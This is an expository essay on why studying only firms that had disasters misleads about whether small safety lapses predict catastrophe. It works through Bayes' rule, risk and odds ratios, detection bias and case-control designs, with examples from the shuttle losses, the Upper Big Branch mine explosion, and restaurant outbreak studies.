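# Do small safety lapses foretell disasters? The problem of studying only the firms that failed

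## What a file of disasters leaves out

Anyone who has to judge a firm before anything has gone badly wrong needs to know whether small safety lapses foretell disasters. This includes an insurer pricing cover for a trucking company and a government deciding how far to trust an AI developer that has broken one of its own safety promises. Much of the evidence people use comes from looking back. When a plant explodes or a bank collapses, investigators go through the records and often find a string of earlier, smaller failures, such as a skipped inspection or an unanswered warning memo. The National Academy of Engineering noted in *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) that such findings are common after catastrophes, with examples ranging from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island to the Concorde crash. Choo (2008) argues in *Organizational Disasters* that most disasters in organisations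 "incubate" over long periods while errors and warning events accumulate.

Even if the firms that had disasters all had earlier lapses, that does not mean a firm with lapses is heading for disaster.

A lapse, here, is a minor breach of a safety rule, procedure or public commitment that causes little or no harm when it happens. A disaster is the rare, severe failure that the lapse is supposed to foretell. The National Academy of Engineering deliberately defined "precursor" broadly, as the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents, while some organisations keep the word for events above a set level of severity. Here it means an earlier event that raises the probability of a disaster, not just one that came first. It is hard to establish whether a given lapse was a precursor in this sense by looking back from disasters. The cases were chosen because a disaster happened,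 which is called selecting on the outcome, so cases without one were never examined.

### The empty column

Suppose a researcher collects ten disasters at ten different firms and finds earlier lapses at nine of them. A two-by-two table, the standard layout for this kind of question, sorts every firm in the industry by whether it had lapses and whether it had a disaster. This is as much of it as the researcher can fill in:

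| | Disaster | No disaster | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lapses | 9 | ? | ? |
| No earlier lapses | 1 | ? | ? |

The question marks stand for the firms that had no disaster, so they were not written about. Forecasting disasters from lapses requires knowing what share of all firms with lapses went on to have a disaster. That calculation needs the total at the end of the table's top row, which further study of the ten failures cannot provide.

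Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, described this problem in political science, where it is usually called "selecting on the dependent variable". Geddes wrote that scholars who study only the countries with the outcome can collect "only half the information needed". The paper's first example is economic growth. Writers on the fast-growing economies of the time mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments tightly controlled labour, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy to grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth in output per head from 1960 to 1982. Across this wider sample, the pattern that had made the theory look obvious disappeared. Repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope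 was slightly negative. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, since a test with two variables cannot do that.

In the same paper, repression and growth did go together quite strongly among East Asian countries alone. But East Asia grew unusually fast, so picking countries by region came close to picking them by growth. A file of firms that ended up in court or on the front page probably has the same defect, even if whoever compiled it didn't set out to choose disasters.

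The psychologist Robyn Dawes did something similar with a single air crash. On 31 October 1979 a Western Airlines jet landed at night in Mexico City on a runway that was closed for construction, and hit a truck. In *A message from psychologists to economists*, Dawes (1999) used the cockpit transcript to pick out five things that preceded the crash. The crew were tired (the pilot had slept five hours in the last 24, the navigator four). There was smog. The radio went dead two minutes before the crash, the control tower told the crew only that they were "to the left of the track", and in the last minute the controller, under stress, confused the two runways. Dawes thought this a reasonable account of what went wrong that night. It would be nearly useless for predicting the next crash, because planes often land safely with tired crews or in bad weather. The crash could not be compared with successful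 landings, because nobody analysed the cockpit recordings of those landings before erasing them.

Studying only the firms that failed is a different mistake from hindsight bias, the tendency to judge past decisions by what is now known, so that the accident seems to have been obvious all along. A historian with no hindsight bias who used only a file of disasters would still have no data on the firms that avoided one. The mistake is also the reverse of survivorship bias, which comes from seeing only the firms that lasted.

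### Turning the probability round

It is easy to slide between two probabilities here. The probability of earlier lapses given a disaster is what the file supplies: nine firms out of ten, or 90%. The probability of a disaster given lapses is what a forecaster wants. Bayes' rule, the formula for reversing a conditional probability, connects them:

P(disaster | lapses) = P(lapses | disaster) × P(disaster) ÷ P(lapses)

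The last two terms are base rates, and the file contains neither of them. A base rate is how common something is in the whole population, in this case disasters and lapses among all firms.

Suppose we record lapses at an industry's 1,000 firms over five years, then count disasters over the next five. Ten firms have a disaster, a base rate of 1%, and nine of those ten had lapses beforehand. How well lapses predict disaster depends on how many of the 1,000 firms had lapses, which might be 300 in a strict industry or 900 in a lax one.

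| | Disaster | No disaster | All firms | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict industry, lapses | 9 | 291 | 300 | 3% |
| Strict industry, no lapses | 1 | 699 | 700 | 0.14% |
| Lax industry, lapses | 9 | 891 | 900 | 1% |
| Lax industry, no lapses | 1 | 99 | 100 | 1% |

By Bayes' rule, a firm with lapses has a 3% chance of disaster in the strict industry (0.9 × 0.01 ÷ 0.3). In the lax industry the chance is 1% (0.9 × 0.01 ÷ 0.9), the same as for firms with clean records, so lapses there predict nothing. Yet the ten case histories could be identical in both industries, down to the skipped inspections and unanswered memos, and nobody could tell from reading them which industry they came from.

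The risk ratio puts the difference into one number. It is the probability of disaster among firms with lapses divided by the probability among firms without them: 21 in the strict industry, 1 in the lax one. With a little rearrangement it also separates what the file contributes from what has to come from elsewhere:

risk ratio = odds of lapses among firms with disasters ÷ odds of lapses among all firms

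The odds of lapses are the number of firms with lapses divided by the number without. The risk ratio is the odds among firms that had disasters divided by the odds among all firms. The file supplies only the first figure, 9 to 1. The odds among all firms are 3 to 7 in the strict industry and 9 to 1 in the lax one. If 950 of the 1,000 firms had lapses, those odds would be 19 to 1 and the risk ratio would fall to about 0.47. Firms with lapses would then have roughly half the risk of the others, even though nine in ten disasters would still follow lapses.

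A lapse can cause a disaster without being much help in predicting one. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia and pierced its wing, and the shuttle broke up as it reentered the atmosphere. According to the National Academy of Engineering, loose foam had struck shuttles on 65 of the 79 missions for which there were photographs. So although foam appears to have been the direct cause of the disaster, knowing only that foam had struck would hardly have helped anyone identify the flight that would end badly.

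### When the missing cases hide a danger

In the examples so far, leaving out the uneventful cases makes lapses look more ominous than they are, but it can also make them look less ominous. *The perils of outcome-based analysis*, a post on the blog *Surfing Complexity*, gives a simple instance. Drunk drivers are involved in 32% of US traffic deaths, which leaves 68% with sober drivers. Someone who looked only at fatal crashes might decide that driving sober was more dangerous, because the crash data don't include the number of sober drivers on the road. If we assume, purely for illustration, that one trip in fifty has a drunk driver, the formula above gives a risk ratio of about 23. A lapse that shows up in only a minority of disasters may still be a strong precursor if it is rare enough when no disaster follows.

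The space shuttle Challenger was lost in January 1986 when a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and hot gas had damaged the rings on several earlier flights. The night before the launch, managers at NASA and at Thiokol, which made the boosters, considered whether cold weather made such damage more likely. They looked at the temperatures of the flights on which damage had occurred. These ranged from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit, with nothing irregular in the spread.

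The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reporting later that year, included the undamaged flights. All four flights with O-rings at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty (15%) at 66 degrees or above. The damaged flights alone, four cold and three warm, seem to show no pattern. The Commission's conclusion that damage was "almost a certainty" below 65 degrees relies heavily on only four cold flights. Still, the full record showed that damage was more common in the cold, and neither organisation had made the comparison before Challenger launched in more extreme conditions than any earlier flight had met.

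This follows from a general statistical result. Collier and Mahoney (1996), who take close study of single cases seriously as a way to find causes, illustrate it in *Insights and Pitfalls* with made-up data in which the outcome rises steadily with the suspected cause. Keeping only the cases with high outcomes cuts the slope of the fitted line from 0.77 to 0.18. A case with little of the suspected cause can have a high outcome only if something else raised it, and such cases flatten the line. A real precursor can therefore look harmless, depending on which cases are selected.

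### A large ratio and a small risk

The evidence that lapses foretell disaster is strongest in the strict industry, where the risk ratio is 21, which would be remarkable in most fields. But 291 of the 300 firms with lapses got through the five years without a disaster, so predicting one at each of them would have been wrong 97% of the time. The ratio doesn't show how large either risk is. Risks of 3% and 0.14% give a ratio of 21, and so do risks of 60% and 2.9%.

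Bayes' rule limits how well a common lapse can predict a rare disaster, however plausible the link between them. Even if all ten failed firms had had lapses, the risk for a firm with lapses could not exceed the base rate of disaster divided by the base rate of lapses, which in the strict industry is 1% ÷ 30%, or 3.3%. Dawes used the same inequality against clinicians who took a common complaint, such as an eating disorder or poor body image, as a sign of an extremely rare history, such as a childhood in a satanic cult.

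Looking backward makes lapses seem more predictive than they are in another way too. In the strict industry, 90% of the firms with disasters had lapses, compared with 29% of the firms without disasters, a gap of 61 percentage points. Looking forward in the same table, 3% of the firms with lapses had disasters, compared with 0.14% of the firms without lapses, a gap of less than three points. In a 1993 paper, Dawes argued that this asymmetry should be expected whenever the outcome being studied is unusual. It grows when the investigator is free to search among many possible antecedents, and grows again when the search relies on memory instead of recorded observations. People writing the history of a disaster usually have that freedom and often rely on memory.

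A 3% risk is still large enough to matter. An inspector with time for 300 visits should spend them on the 300 firms with lapses, because nine of the ten disasters will happen there. Whether a 3% risk would justify closing a firm depends on how much damage a disaster would do, which the risk ratio doesn't measure.

Many studies report an odds ratio, which compares odds instead of risks. In the strict industry, the odds of disaster are 9 to 291 for firms with lapses and 1 to 699 for firms without, so the odds ratio is 21.6. This is close to the risk ratio of 21 because disasters are rare. If they were ten times as common in both groups, the risk ratio would still be 21, but the odds ratio would be nearly 30. The difference matters because studies that start from failed firms and add similar firms for comparison usually yield only the odds ratio.

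Some regulators estimate the forward probability directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program ranks events at power plants by their "conditional core damage probability", the chance of damage to the reactor core given that the event has happened. Core damage is too rare to estimate this chance by counting cases, so analysts calculate it from models of how a plant can fail. They start with reports of events, whether or not a disaster followed. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) records 165 such reports in 2024. Initial screening removed 141 of them, about 85%, and left 24 for analysis as potential precursors.

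### Opportunity and scrutiny

Even a table with all four cells filled in can mislead if firms differ in exposure, meaning how much opportunity they had to lapse or to fail, measured in hours worked, vehicles run or models released. (Epidemiologists use "exposure" for the suspected cause itself, here the lapses, as Oregon State University's *Introduction to 2 x 2 Tables, Epidemiologic Study Design* does.) Suppose the 300 firms with lapses in the strict industry are large and work ten million hours each over the period, while the 700 others are small and work half a million hours each. The large firms then have nine disasters in three billion hours, or 3 per billion, and the small firms have one in 350 million, or 2.9 per billion. The large firms had more lapses and more disasters because they worked more hours. Their disaster rate is 21 times that of the small firms when counted per firm,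 but about the same when counted per hour.

The other reason is that somebody has to notice a lapse before it can go into the table. James Bagian, who ran patient safety for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, warned that self-reports cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen. Bagian (2004), in *The Opportunity of Precursors*, describes a patient pinned against a magnetic resonance scanner by "sandbags" that turned out to hold magnetic particles. The department's reporting system contained no earlier case of this kind, but when staff went to hospitals and asked, they found similar problems were quite common.

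Investigators may spend years in the files of a firm that has had a disaster, while other firms get only an occasional inspection. Detection bias is a gap in recorded lapses that comes from how hard someone looked, not from how the firms behaved. In the lax industry from the example above, 900 firms have lapses, and lapses don't predict disaster. If investigators find every lapse at the ten failed firms, but inspectors miss the lapses at 600 of the other firms that had them, the resulting table will be identical to the strict industry's, with a risk ratio of 21.

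## Disaster histories and what they can establish

Scholars study disasters partly because they are better documented than uneventful years at other firms. Roberto (2008), in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*, reviews research on catastrophes from Three Mile Island to the space shuttle Columbia. Official investigations describe in detail how an organisation worked and where it went wrong, which theorists need to know. Histories of BP, Boeing and the Californian utility PG&E draw on similar records. Companies that avoid disaster rarely publish anything comparable.

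Geddes's rule against choosing cases by their outcome would disqualify nearly all this work as a test of what causes disasters. Geddes wrote that such studies are ideal for examining in detail how things come about. They can reveal plausible causes, and anomalies that current theories cannot explain, but testing the theories drawn from them requires other cases.

### Defeats without revolutions

Geddes applied the rule to an admired book, Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979). Skocpol argued that the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions grew out of pressure from foreign powers. Threatened rulers tried reforms, the dominant class resisted, the elite split, and peasants whose villages ran their own affairs rebelled. Skocpol used countries without revolutions to check some links in this chain, but not the link with foreign threat.

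To check the theory, Geddes examined nine Latin American countries that seemed to have the social structure it requires. She counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and either was invaded or lost territory, and then looked for a revolution within the next twenty years.

| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Defeated in the previous 20 years | 1 | 7 |
| Not defeated | 2 | "All others" |

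Only one of the eight defeats led to a revolution, and two of the three revolutions happened without a prior defeat. Geddes thought Skocpol would have reached different conclusions from a broader set of cases.

Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), agreed with the criticism of Skocpol's method but not with this reading of the table. Seven defeats without a revolution disprove the claim that defeat always brings revolution, but whether defeat makes revolution more likely depends on how the rate after defeat, 1 in 8, compares with the rate among countries that had not lost a war. To estimate that second rate, Sekhon took the four countries that appear nowhere else in the table and divided their history since independence into 20-year blocks. This gave about 34 uneventful blocks and a rate of about 1 in 18. Counting such blocks in all nine countries lowered the rate to about 1 in 34.

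Revolution was two to four times as common after a defeat, but the whole difference comes from one revolution, Bolivia's in 1952. If three revolutions fell at random among the 44 observations in Sekhon's more cautious version, there would be about a 46% chance of at least one falling among the eight defeats. The table doesn't refute Skocpol's theory, but it gives the theory little support.

People often answer disaster histories as Geddes answered Skocpol, by naming firms with equally bad records that never had a disaster. These examples show only that lapses don't always end in disaster, which few people would dispute. Lapses could still double the risk, and to find out whether they do, researchers would have to count the disasters at firms with clean records too.

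Collier and Mahoney objected to the choice of countries. Adding cases improves a comparison only if the same causes operate in all of them, and Skocpol had limited the theory to wealthy, politically ambitious agrarian states with no colonial past, expressly excluding Mexico in 1910 and Bolivia in 1952. If revolutions in former colonies have different causes, Latin American cases are weak evidence about France. Collier and Mahoney had a related doubt about Geddes's work on labour repression and growth. Choosing fast-growing countries should flatten the relationship between the two, yet Geddes found a steeper one in fast-growing East Asia than in the wider sample. This suggested to them that repression might work differently in different groups of countries.

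They also disagreed about where a history should stop. The economist Albert Hirschman had suggested that Chile would learn to control inflation, and Geddes criticised him because his data ended with two unusually good years, 1960 and 1961. Inflation soon rose again. Collier and Mahoney found that Geddes's quotation left out a sentence in which Hirschman allowed for the opposite outcome. They added that an unlucky end date causes error but not bias, because it can mislead in either direction. That argument doesn't apply to disaster histories, which always stop at the disaster and so always make the years before it look like a decline.

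According to Seawright, scholars have disputed Geddes's criticism, and writers on qualitative methods no longer give it sustained attention. Setting it aside may be reasonable for people who want to explain one revolution. Mahoney and Goertz distinguish explaining individual cases from estimating the average effect of a cause. An insurer or regulator who wants to know what a lapse implies about a firm needs an average effect, so the criticism still holds for them.

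### Following the chain inside one disaster

A historian can also look for causes by following events step by step within a single disaster, without comparing firms. Political scientists call this process tracing. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) sorts the evidence into four kinds by how strongly it can support or undermine an explanation. Failing a "hoop test" rules an explanation out, but passing doesn't confirm it. "Smoking gun" evidence confirms an explanation, but its absence doesn't rule the explanation out. A "straw in the wind" makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible, and a "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals.

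Research on the Challenger accident contains something close to a hoop test. Many scholars blamed the decision to launch on groupthink, the pressure to agree that builds up inside a small, close-knit group. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose 1996 book Roberto summarises, pointed out that 34 people took part in the teleconference the night before the launch, and some of them did not know each other. She could therefore rule out the usual version of groupthink without studying any other launch.

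Vaughan's own explanation was the "normalization of deviance". NASA's engineers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. When they found slight erosion after an otherwise successful early flight, they treated it as an anomaly. When it kept happening, they reasoned that the joint had enough backup to be safe. Over the years they came to expect erosion, then to accept more of it.

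After Columbia broke up in 2003, Duane Deal, a retired general on the investigation board, summed up its findings: "The foam did it. The organization allowed it." The two sentences need different kinds of evidence. The board could trace the damage step by step from the loose foam to the melted wing, and engineers have tested the physics behind each step many times in cases where nothing went wrong. The claim about the organisation implies that a better-run agency would have grounded the shuttle or fixed the foam. Physics can't establish that claim, which requires evidence of how other organisations treat a recurring fault that has not yet hurt anyone.

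Mahoney describes process tracing as combining existing generalisations with observations from a single case. Its conclusions can therefore be no more reliable than those generalisations. If a historian assumes that organisations which tolerate small breaches drift towards large failures, memos about small breaches will seem to show what caused a disaster. The historian cannot then use the same memos as evidence for the assumption.

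Collier and Mahoney wrote in 1996 that tracing causes within a case cannot overcome selection bias. In 2011 Collier listed selection bias among the problems that process tracing can help address. Both statements can be true if they answer different questions. Detailed evidence can show that a lapse contributed to an explosion, even if the historian chose that explosion for its death toll, but it cannot make the case typical. Extreme outcomes usually require several things to go wrong together, and Collier and Mahoney warned that researchers who find such a combination in extreme cases may wrongly extend it to ordinary ones.

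They still thought it a mistake to dismiss studies in which every case has the same outcome. When people know little about an outcome, examining one or two cases closely may teach them more than a broad survey by someone who doesn't yet know what to measure. A single disaster is also enough to prove that a mechanism is possible, as the loss of Columbia proved that foam, though light, could destroy a shuttle.

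Comparing several disasters can also show that a condition was present every time, which Collier and Mahoney treat as a process of elimination. One disaster without earlier lapses would disprove the claim that lapses are necessary. If investigators found lapses before ten disasters out of ten, and the ten were a random sample of such disasters, we could be 95% confident that lapses precede at least 74% of them. That would help clear firms with no lapses at all, since they would be unlikely to have a disaster of that kind. We would learn much less about firms that did have lapses, because disaster histories cannot establish how often lapses end in disaster, however many we collect.

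### What a search turns up

Even a finding that a pattern was "present every time" depends on how hard people look for it. Roberto reports that the Columbia board worked closely with Vaughan and again found a pattern of normalised deviance at NASA. The board may well have been right, but to learn whether the pattern sets NASA apart, investigators with the same expertise would have to spend as long in the files of agencies that have not lost a spacecraft.

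An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010 and led officials to review many records. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) inspects mines and cites them for violations. It can impose tougher sanctions on a mine with a "pattern of violations" after warning it that a potential pattern exists. After the explosion, the agency discovered that a computer error had left Upper Big Branch off its latest list of mines to be warned.

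In a history of Upper Big Branch alone, the missing warning would look like a fatal mistake. After the 29 deaths there, the Department of Labor's auditors checked how the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had treated other mines, which they might not otherwise have done. *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations Authority* (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2010) reported three logic errors in the agency's computer program. It also reported that ten other coal mines had met the criteria for a warning but received none, because managers had capped the number of warnings to save staff time. None of those ten had an explosion on the scale of Upper Big Branch.

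Inspectors found many violations when they searched harder at mines that had not exploded. In September 2010, the US Mine Safety and Health Administration announced that its inspectors had made special "impact inspections" at 111 mines between April and August. At some they arrived in the evening, drove unmarked vehicles, or seized the phones so that nobody on the surface could warn the miners underground. They recorded 2,660 violations, about 24 per mine. The agency classed 45% of these as "significant and substantial", its term for violations that could contribute seriously to a hazard. It had picked the mines partly for their poor records, so 24 is probably well above what a similar search would find at an average mine. Even so, a historian could use those inspection reports to make many of the 111 mines look headed for disaster.

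One way to limit detection bias is to use only records that inspectors made before the disaster, both at mines that failed and at mines that didn't. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General tested the Mine Safety and Health Administration's enforcement data and found no problems with their accuracy or completeness. Those data allow a fairer assessment of Upper Big Branch than evidence investigators gathered afterward.

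### Upper Big Branch among its neighbours

Massey Energy, which owned Upper Big Branch, said after the explosion that the mine's rate of violations was in line with the national average. NPR's *Other Massey Mines Showed A Pattern Of Violations* quotes a correction from Ellen Smith, who owned a mine-safety trade publication. Inspectors had found 0.94 violations per inspection day at Upper Big Branch, compared with an average of 0.71 for underground mines of its type. Counting per inspection day partly adjusts for how often inspectors visit a mine. Upper Big Branch's rate was 32% above average, which is poor but doesn't suggest that the mine was exceptional.

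Three lists of other mines with poor records appeared in the weeks after the explosion. Schmidt's *US regulator targets 48 US mines escaping scrutiny* describes a list of 48 mines released by George Miller, who chaired the House committee on education and labor. MSHA published its own list of mines for an inspection blitz, and NPR went through the 2009 records of Massey's other underground mines.

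| List | Size | How mines came to be on it |
|---|---|---|
| House committee | 48 mines, 32 of them coal | Would have received a warning in October 2009 if their owners had not contested citations |
| MSHA | 57 coal mines | Significant or repeated violations, with a focus on methane, ventilation and rock dust |
| NPR | 10 of Massey's 35 active underground coal mines | Injury rate above the national rate |

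The committee's list of 48 mines, which includes Upper Big Branch, exists because the agency was legally bound to count only final citations when it looked for a pattern. An owner could therefore keep a mine's official record cleaner by appealing. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, some people had warned when the agency adopted the rule in 1990 that it would encourage owners to challenge every serious citation. SEJ's *Mines in 21 States Outed for Habitual Safety Violations* (2010) reports that about 16,000 appeals were waiting by April 2010, up from 2,100 in 2006. Schmidt explains that a mine qualified for a warning only if it had at least 20 significant and substantial violations in two years, several tougher enforcement actions, and a violation rate 25% above the industry average.

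The committee's and the agency's lists of mines with bad records overlap little. Apart from Upper Big Branch, the committee named 31 coal operations, and only about seven of them are among the agency's 57. This is partly because the agency was looking for conditions that could cause another explosion, while the committee's list includes surface mines and a processing plant, where methane cannot build up as it does underground. Collier and Mahoney's objection to the Latin American test applies here too, because a surface mine with many violations provides little evidence about whether violations lead to explosions underground.

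NPR's list has a different weakness. Reporters examined Massey's mines because one of them had exploded, so the list was indirectly selected on the outcome. Still, the comparison makes Upper Big Branch look less unusual. Four Massey mines other than Upper Big Branch had injury rates more than twice the national rate of 4.03 per 200,000 hours worked. The worst was Tiller No. 1 in Virginia, at 9.78. Bad records were not limited to Massey either, since other companies controlled 49 of the 57 mines on the agency's list.

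The committee and the agency chose mines by their lapses. Collier and Mahoney similarly recommend that researchers who care most about extreme outcomes choose cases by a suspected cause and then look at what happened. But both lists were made after the explosion, and neither includes mines with good records. They help fill the top row of the two-by-two table but leave the bottom row empty.

The agency's routine screening is a better place to start, because most of it took place before anyone knew which mine would explode, so it can be followed forwards from lapses to disaster. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that five rounds of screening between June 2007 and September 2009 flagged 89 mines, and that a correct program would have added Upper Big Branch. In September 2010, MSHA was still calling the explosion there the worst US mining disaster in almost 40 years, so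 no other flagged mine had had a deadlier one. This suggests that, counting Upper Big Branch as flagged, roughly one flagged mine in ninety had a disaster on that scale within about three years. The figure rests on a single event and doesn't cover other unflagged mines.

### Inspectors changed the risk they were measuring

The violations at the other 89 mines were not necessarily harmless. The agency sent warnings to 68 of them. To avoid the tougher sanctions, a mine then had to cut its rate of serious violations by 30% or bring it down to the national average for similar mines. District managers eventually recommended sanctions for nine, but the agency did not enforce them against any. If some of the others made real improvements, the warnings may have prevented accidents.

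It is hard to tell how much the warnings helped. Of the ten coal mines that received no warning because of the cap, eight later reduced their rate of serious violations anyway, and two got worse. Inspectors kept visiting these mines, which may explain the improvement. The improvement may also reflect regression to the mean, since a mine flagged after two unusually bad years will tend to have a better record in the next two even if nobody does anything.

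The April 2010 inspection blitz had mixed results. CAM Mining's Mine No. 28 in Kentucky, which was on both the committee's list and MSHA's, received 42 citations and orders that month. When inspectors returned in July, they issued 73, and the share they classed as significant and substantial rose from nearly 31% to nearly 44%. At Tri-State One in Tennessee, the number of citations and orders rose from 33 to 38, and MSHA shut the mine down.

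Once Tri-State One was closed, it could not have an explosion that killed 29 miners. In a simple table of lapses and disasters, it would still count as a mine with many lapses and no disaster, and so as evidence that lapses don't matter. The more effectively inspectors respond to lapses, the weaker the link between lapses and disasters will appear. Studies that follow all US mines have the same problem, because inspectors everywhere pay more attention to mines with bad records.

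### The launches nobody counted

Comparing Upper Big Branch with other mines makes its safety record seem less remarkable. But before the Challenger launch, managers looked only at the seven flights with O-ring damage. Including the 17 flights without damage, all of which had launched at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or above, would have made the danger clearer.

The launch temperatures in the Presidential Commission's report make it possible to work out how much those 17 flights add. With the seven damaged flights alone, there is nothing to calculate, because nobody can tell whether four launches at 63 degrees or below is a lot without knowing how many there had been in all. The full record of 24 flights contains only those four. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

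(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) = 0.0033

or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line at 63 degrees comes from looking at the data first. But the risk of being wrong was not the same on both sides. Delaying would have cost NASA some time.

Vaughan's account helps explain why damage by itself no longer alarmed people. Shuttles had returned safely with eroded O-rings often enough that engineers treated erosion as an acceptable risk, and a list of damaged flights would have looked familiar. Some engineers on the teleconference argued that the cold could make the O-rings fail and asked for a postponement. Data from the flights without O-ring damage would have strengthened their case.

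## Comparing failed firms with similar firms that did not fail

Adding the 17 undamaged shuttle flights to the seven damaged ones made it possible to compare flights with and without damage. Case-control studies in epidemiology are designed to make this kind of comparison. Researchers collect failures (cases) and members of the same population that did not fail (controls), then compare the two groups' earlier records. The method suits rare outcomes because researchers can study ten disasters without gathering the records of a whole industry.

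### From a sample to an odds ratio

In the strict industry described earlier, ten of 1,000 firms had a disaster. A researcher would take all ten as cases and draw perhaps 100 controls at random from the other 990, then check the cases and controls for lapses, using only records that inspectors made before the disasters. Nine of the ten cases had lapses, as did 291 of the other 990 firms. A random sample of 100 from those 990 should therefore include about 29 firms with lapses.

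| | Disaster | No disaster (sample of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier lapses | 9 | 29 |
| No earlier lapses | 1 | 71 |

The odds of lapses are 9 to 1 among the cases and 29 to 71 among the controls, which gives an odds ratio of 22. The odds ratio for the whole industry was 21.6, and the difference is due to rounding. Sampling reduced both numbers in the right-hand column by about the same factor, from 291 and 699 to 29 and 71, so the ratio between them barely changed. The researcher worked backwards from disasters to lapses, but the odds ratio is the same in the other direction, since the odds ratio for disaster given lapses is (9 ÷ 29) ÷ (1 ÷ 71), which is also 22.

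The risks don't come through so well. In this table 9 of the 38 firms with lapses had a disaster, or 24%, when the true figure is 3%. With 20 controls instead of 100, about six would have lapses, and the apparent risk would jump to 9 in 15, or 60%. These percentages depend on how many controls the researcher decided to draw. King and Zeng (2002), in *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies*, set out how to recover the real risk by bringing in the base rate of failure from outside the study. Bayes' rule also needs the share of all firms with lapses, which follows from the base rate and the two groups' records:

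P(lapses) = P(lapses | disaster) × base rate + P(lapses | no disaster) × (1 − base rate)

With a base rate of 1%, that share is about 30%, which gives the correct risk of 3%. If 10% of firms had disasters, and the odds ratio and the percentage of firms with lapses in each group stayed the same, the risk would be about 25%.

When the researcher chooses the controls also matters. In the classic design, the researcher chooses them at the end of the period from firms that never failed. In what King and Zeng call a density design, the researcher compares each failing firm with others still at risk on the same date, so a firm can be a control in March and a case in November if it fails then. This gives a ratio of failure rates without assuming that failures are rare. It also requires data on fewer firms, since about five controls per failure can give nearly the same precision as using every firm.

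### Who belongs in the comparison

Controls should come from the population that produced the cases, so that any of them would have entered the study as a case if it had failed. Researchers also have to choose them without regard to their lapses. Many studies match each case to controls of similar size, place or date, so that a difference in exposure isn't mistaken for a difference in safety. Researchers can match too closely, however. If they matched restaurants on their inspection grades, both groups would have the same grades, and grades would seem to predict nothing.

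Restaurants suit this method because health departments inspect them routinely and outbreaks of food poisoning are common enough to count, though these outbreaks are far smaller events than an explosion or a lost shuttle. In *Systematic Environmental Evaluations To Identify Food Safety Differences between Outbreak and Nonoutbreak Restaurants*, Hedberg, Smith and colleagues (2006) examined 22 outbreaks, with a median of 15 people ill, for a network that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had set up.

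They compared those 22 restaurants with 347 others. The main difference was that 32% of the outbreak restaurants had a kitchen manager with a food-safety certificate, compared with 71% of the controls, an odds ratio of 0.2. But a restaurant could be a control only if it had no known outbreak in the past three years and no illness complaint in the past year. The complaint rule did not apply to the outbreak restaurants. If badly run kitchens draw more complaints, the rule removed some of them from the control group only and made certification look more protective than it is. The specialists also visited the outbreak restaurants after the outbreak, when managers had good reason to change things, and they reached only 22 of the 107 eligible restaurants.

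*Application of Restaurant Inspection Data Analysis to Increase Assurance of Food Safety* (Petran, 2012) compared Minnesota restaurants that had outbreaks with 91 controls. All the controls belonged to chains, which tend to have company-wide safety programmes, while many of the outbreak restaurants were independent. Petran judged this comparison unfair and repeated it with chain outlets only. The second comparison still had a timing problem, because the records for each outbreak restaurant included the first routine inspection after the outbreak as well as those before it.

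### Inspection scores before an outbreak

The clearest sign that inspections can predict outbreaks comes from Seattle and the surrounding county. *Results of routine restaurant inspections can predict outbreaks of foodborne illness* (Irwin, Ballard and colleagues, 1989) compared 28 restaurants that had outbreaks between January 1986 and March 1987 with two controls each, from the same health district and matched on the date of inspection. At the last routine inspection before the outbreak, the restaurants with outbreaks averaged 83.8 out of 100 and the controls 90.9. Restaurants with poor scores were five times as likely to have an outbreak as those with better ones, and restaurants that broke the rules on keeping risky foods hot or cold enough were ten times as likely.

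Even a tenfold increase in risk can leave an outbreak unlikely. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) includes inspection records for 49 Tennessee restaurants that health departments identified as the source of an outbreak from 1999 to 2002. The state had about 13,000 restaurants, so roughly one in a thousand had such an outbreak each year. If Seattle's ratios held at that base rate, a restaurant with a poor score would have at most a 0.5% chance of a known outbreak in a year, and one with a temperature violation would have at most about a 1% chance.

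It is doubtful whether Seattle's ratios hold elsewhere. In *An assessment of the ability of routine restaurant inspections to predict food-borne outbreaks*, Cruz, Katz and Suarez (2001) compared 51 restaurants in Miami-Dade County that had outbreaks in 1995 with 76 chosen at random from those that had none. The two groups did not differ in overall inspection result or in their average number of critical violations, the kind most likely to make someone ill. Only evidence of vermin was more common before outbreaks (odds ratio 3.3, 95% confidence interval 1.1 to 13.1).

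In Tennessee, the 49 outbreak restaurants averaged 81.2 at their last routine inspection, while the average for all inspections was 82.2. The difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is loose, though, because the state average covers 1993 to April 2000, when scores rose from 80.2 to 83.8, and the outbreaks came at the end of that period or after it. Against the 2000 average, the shortfall is 2.6 points, still much less than the seven-point gap in Seattle.

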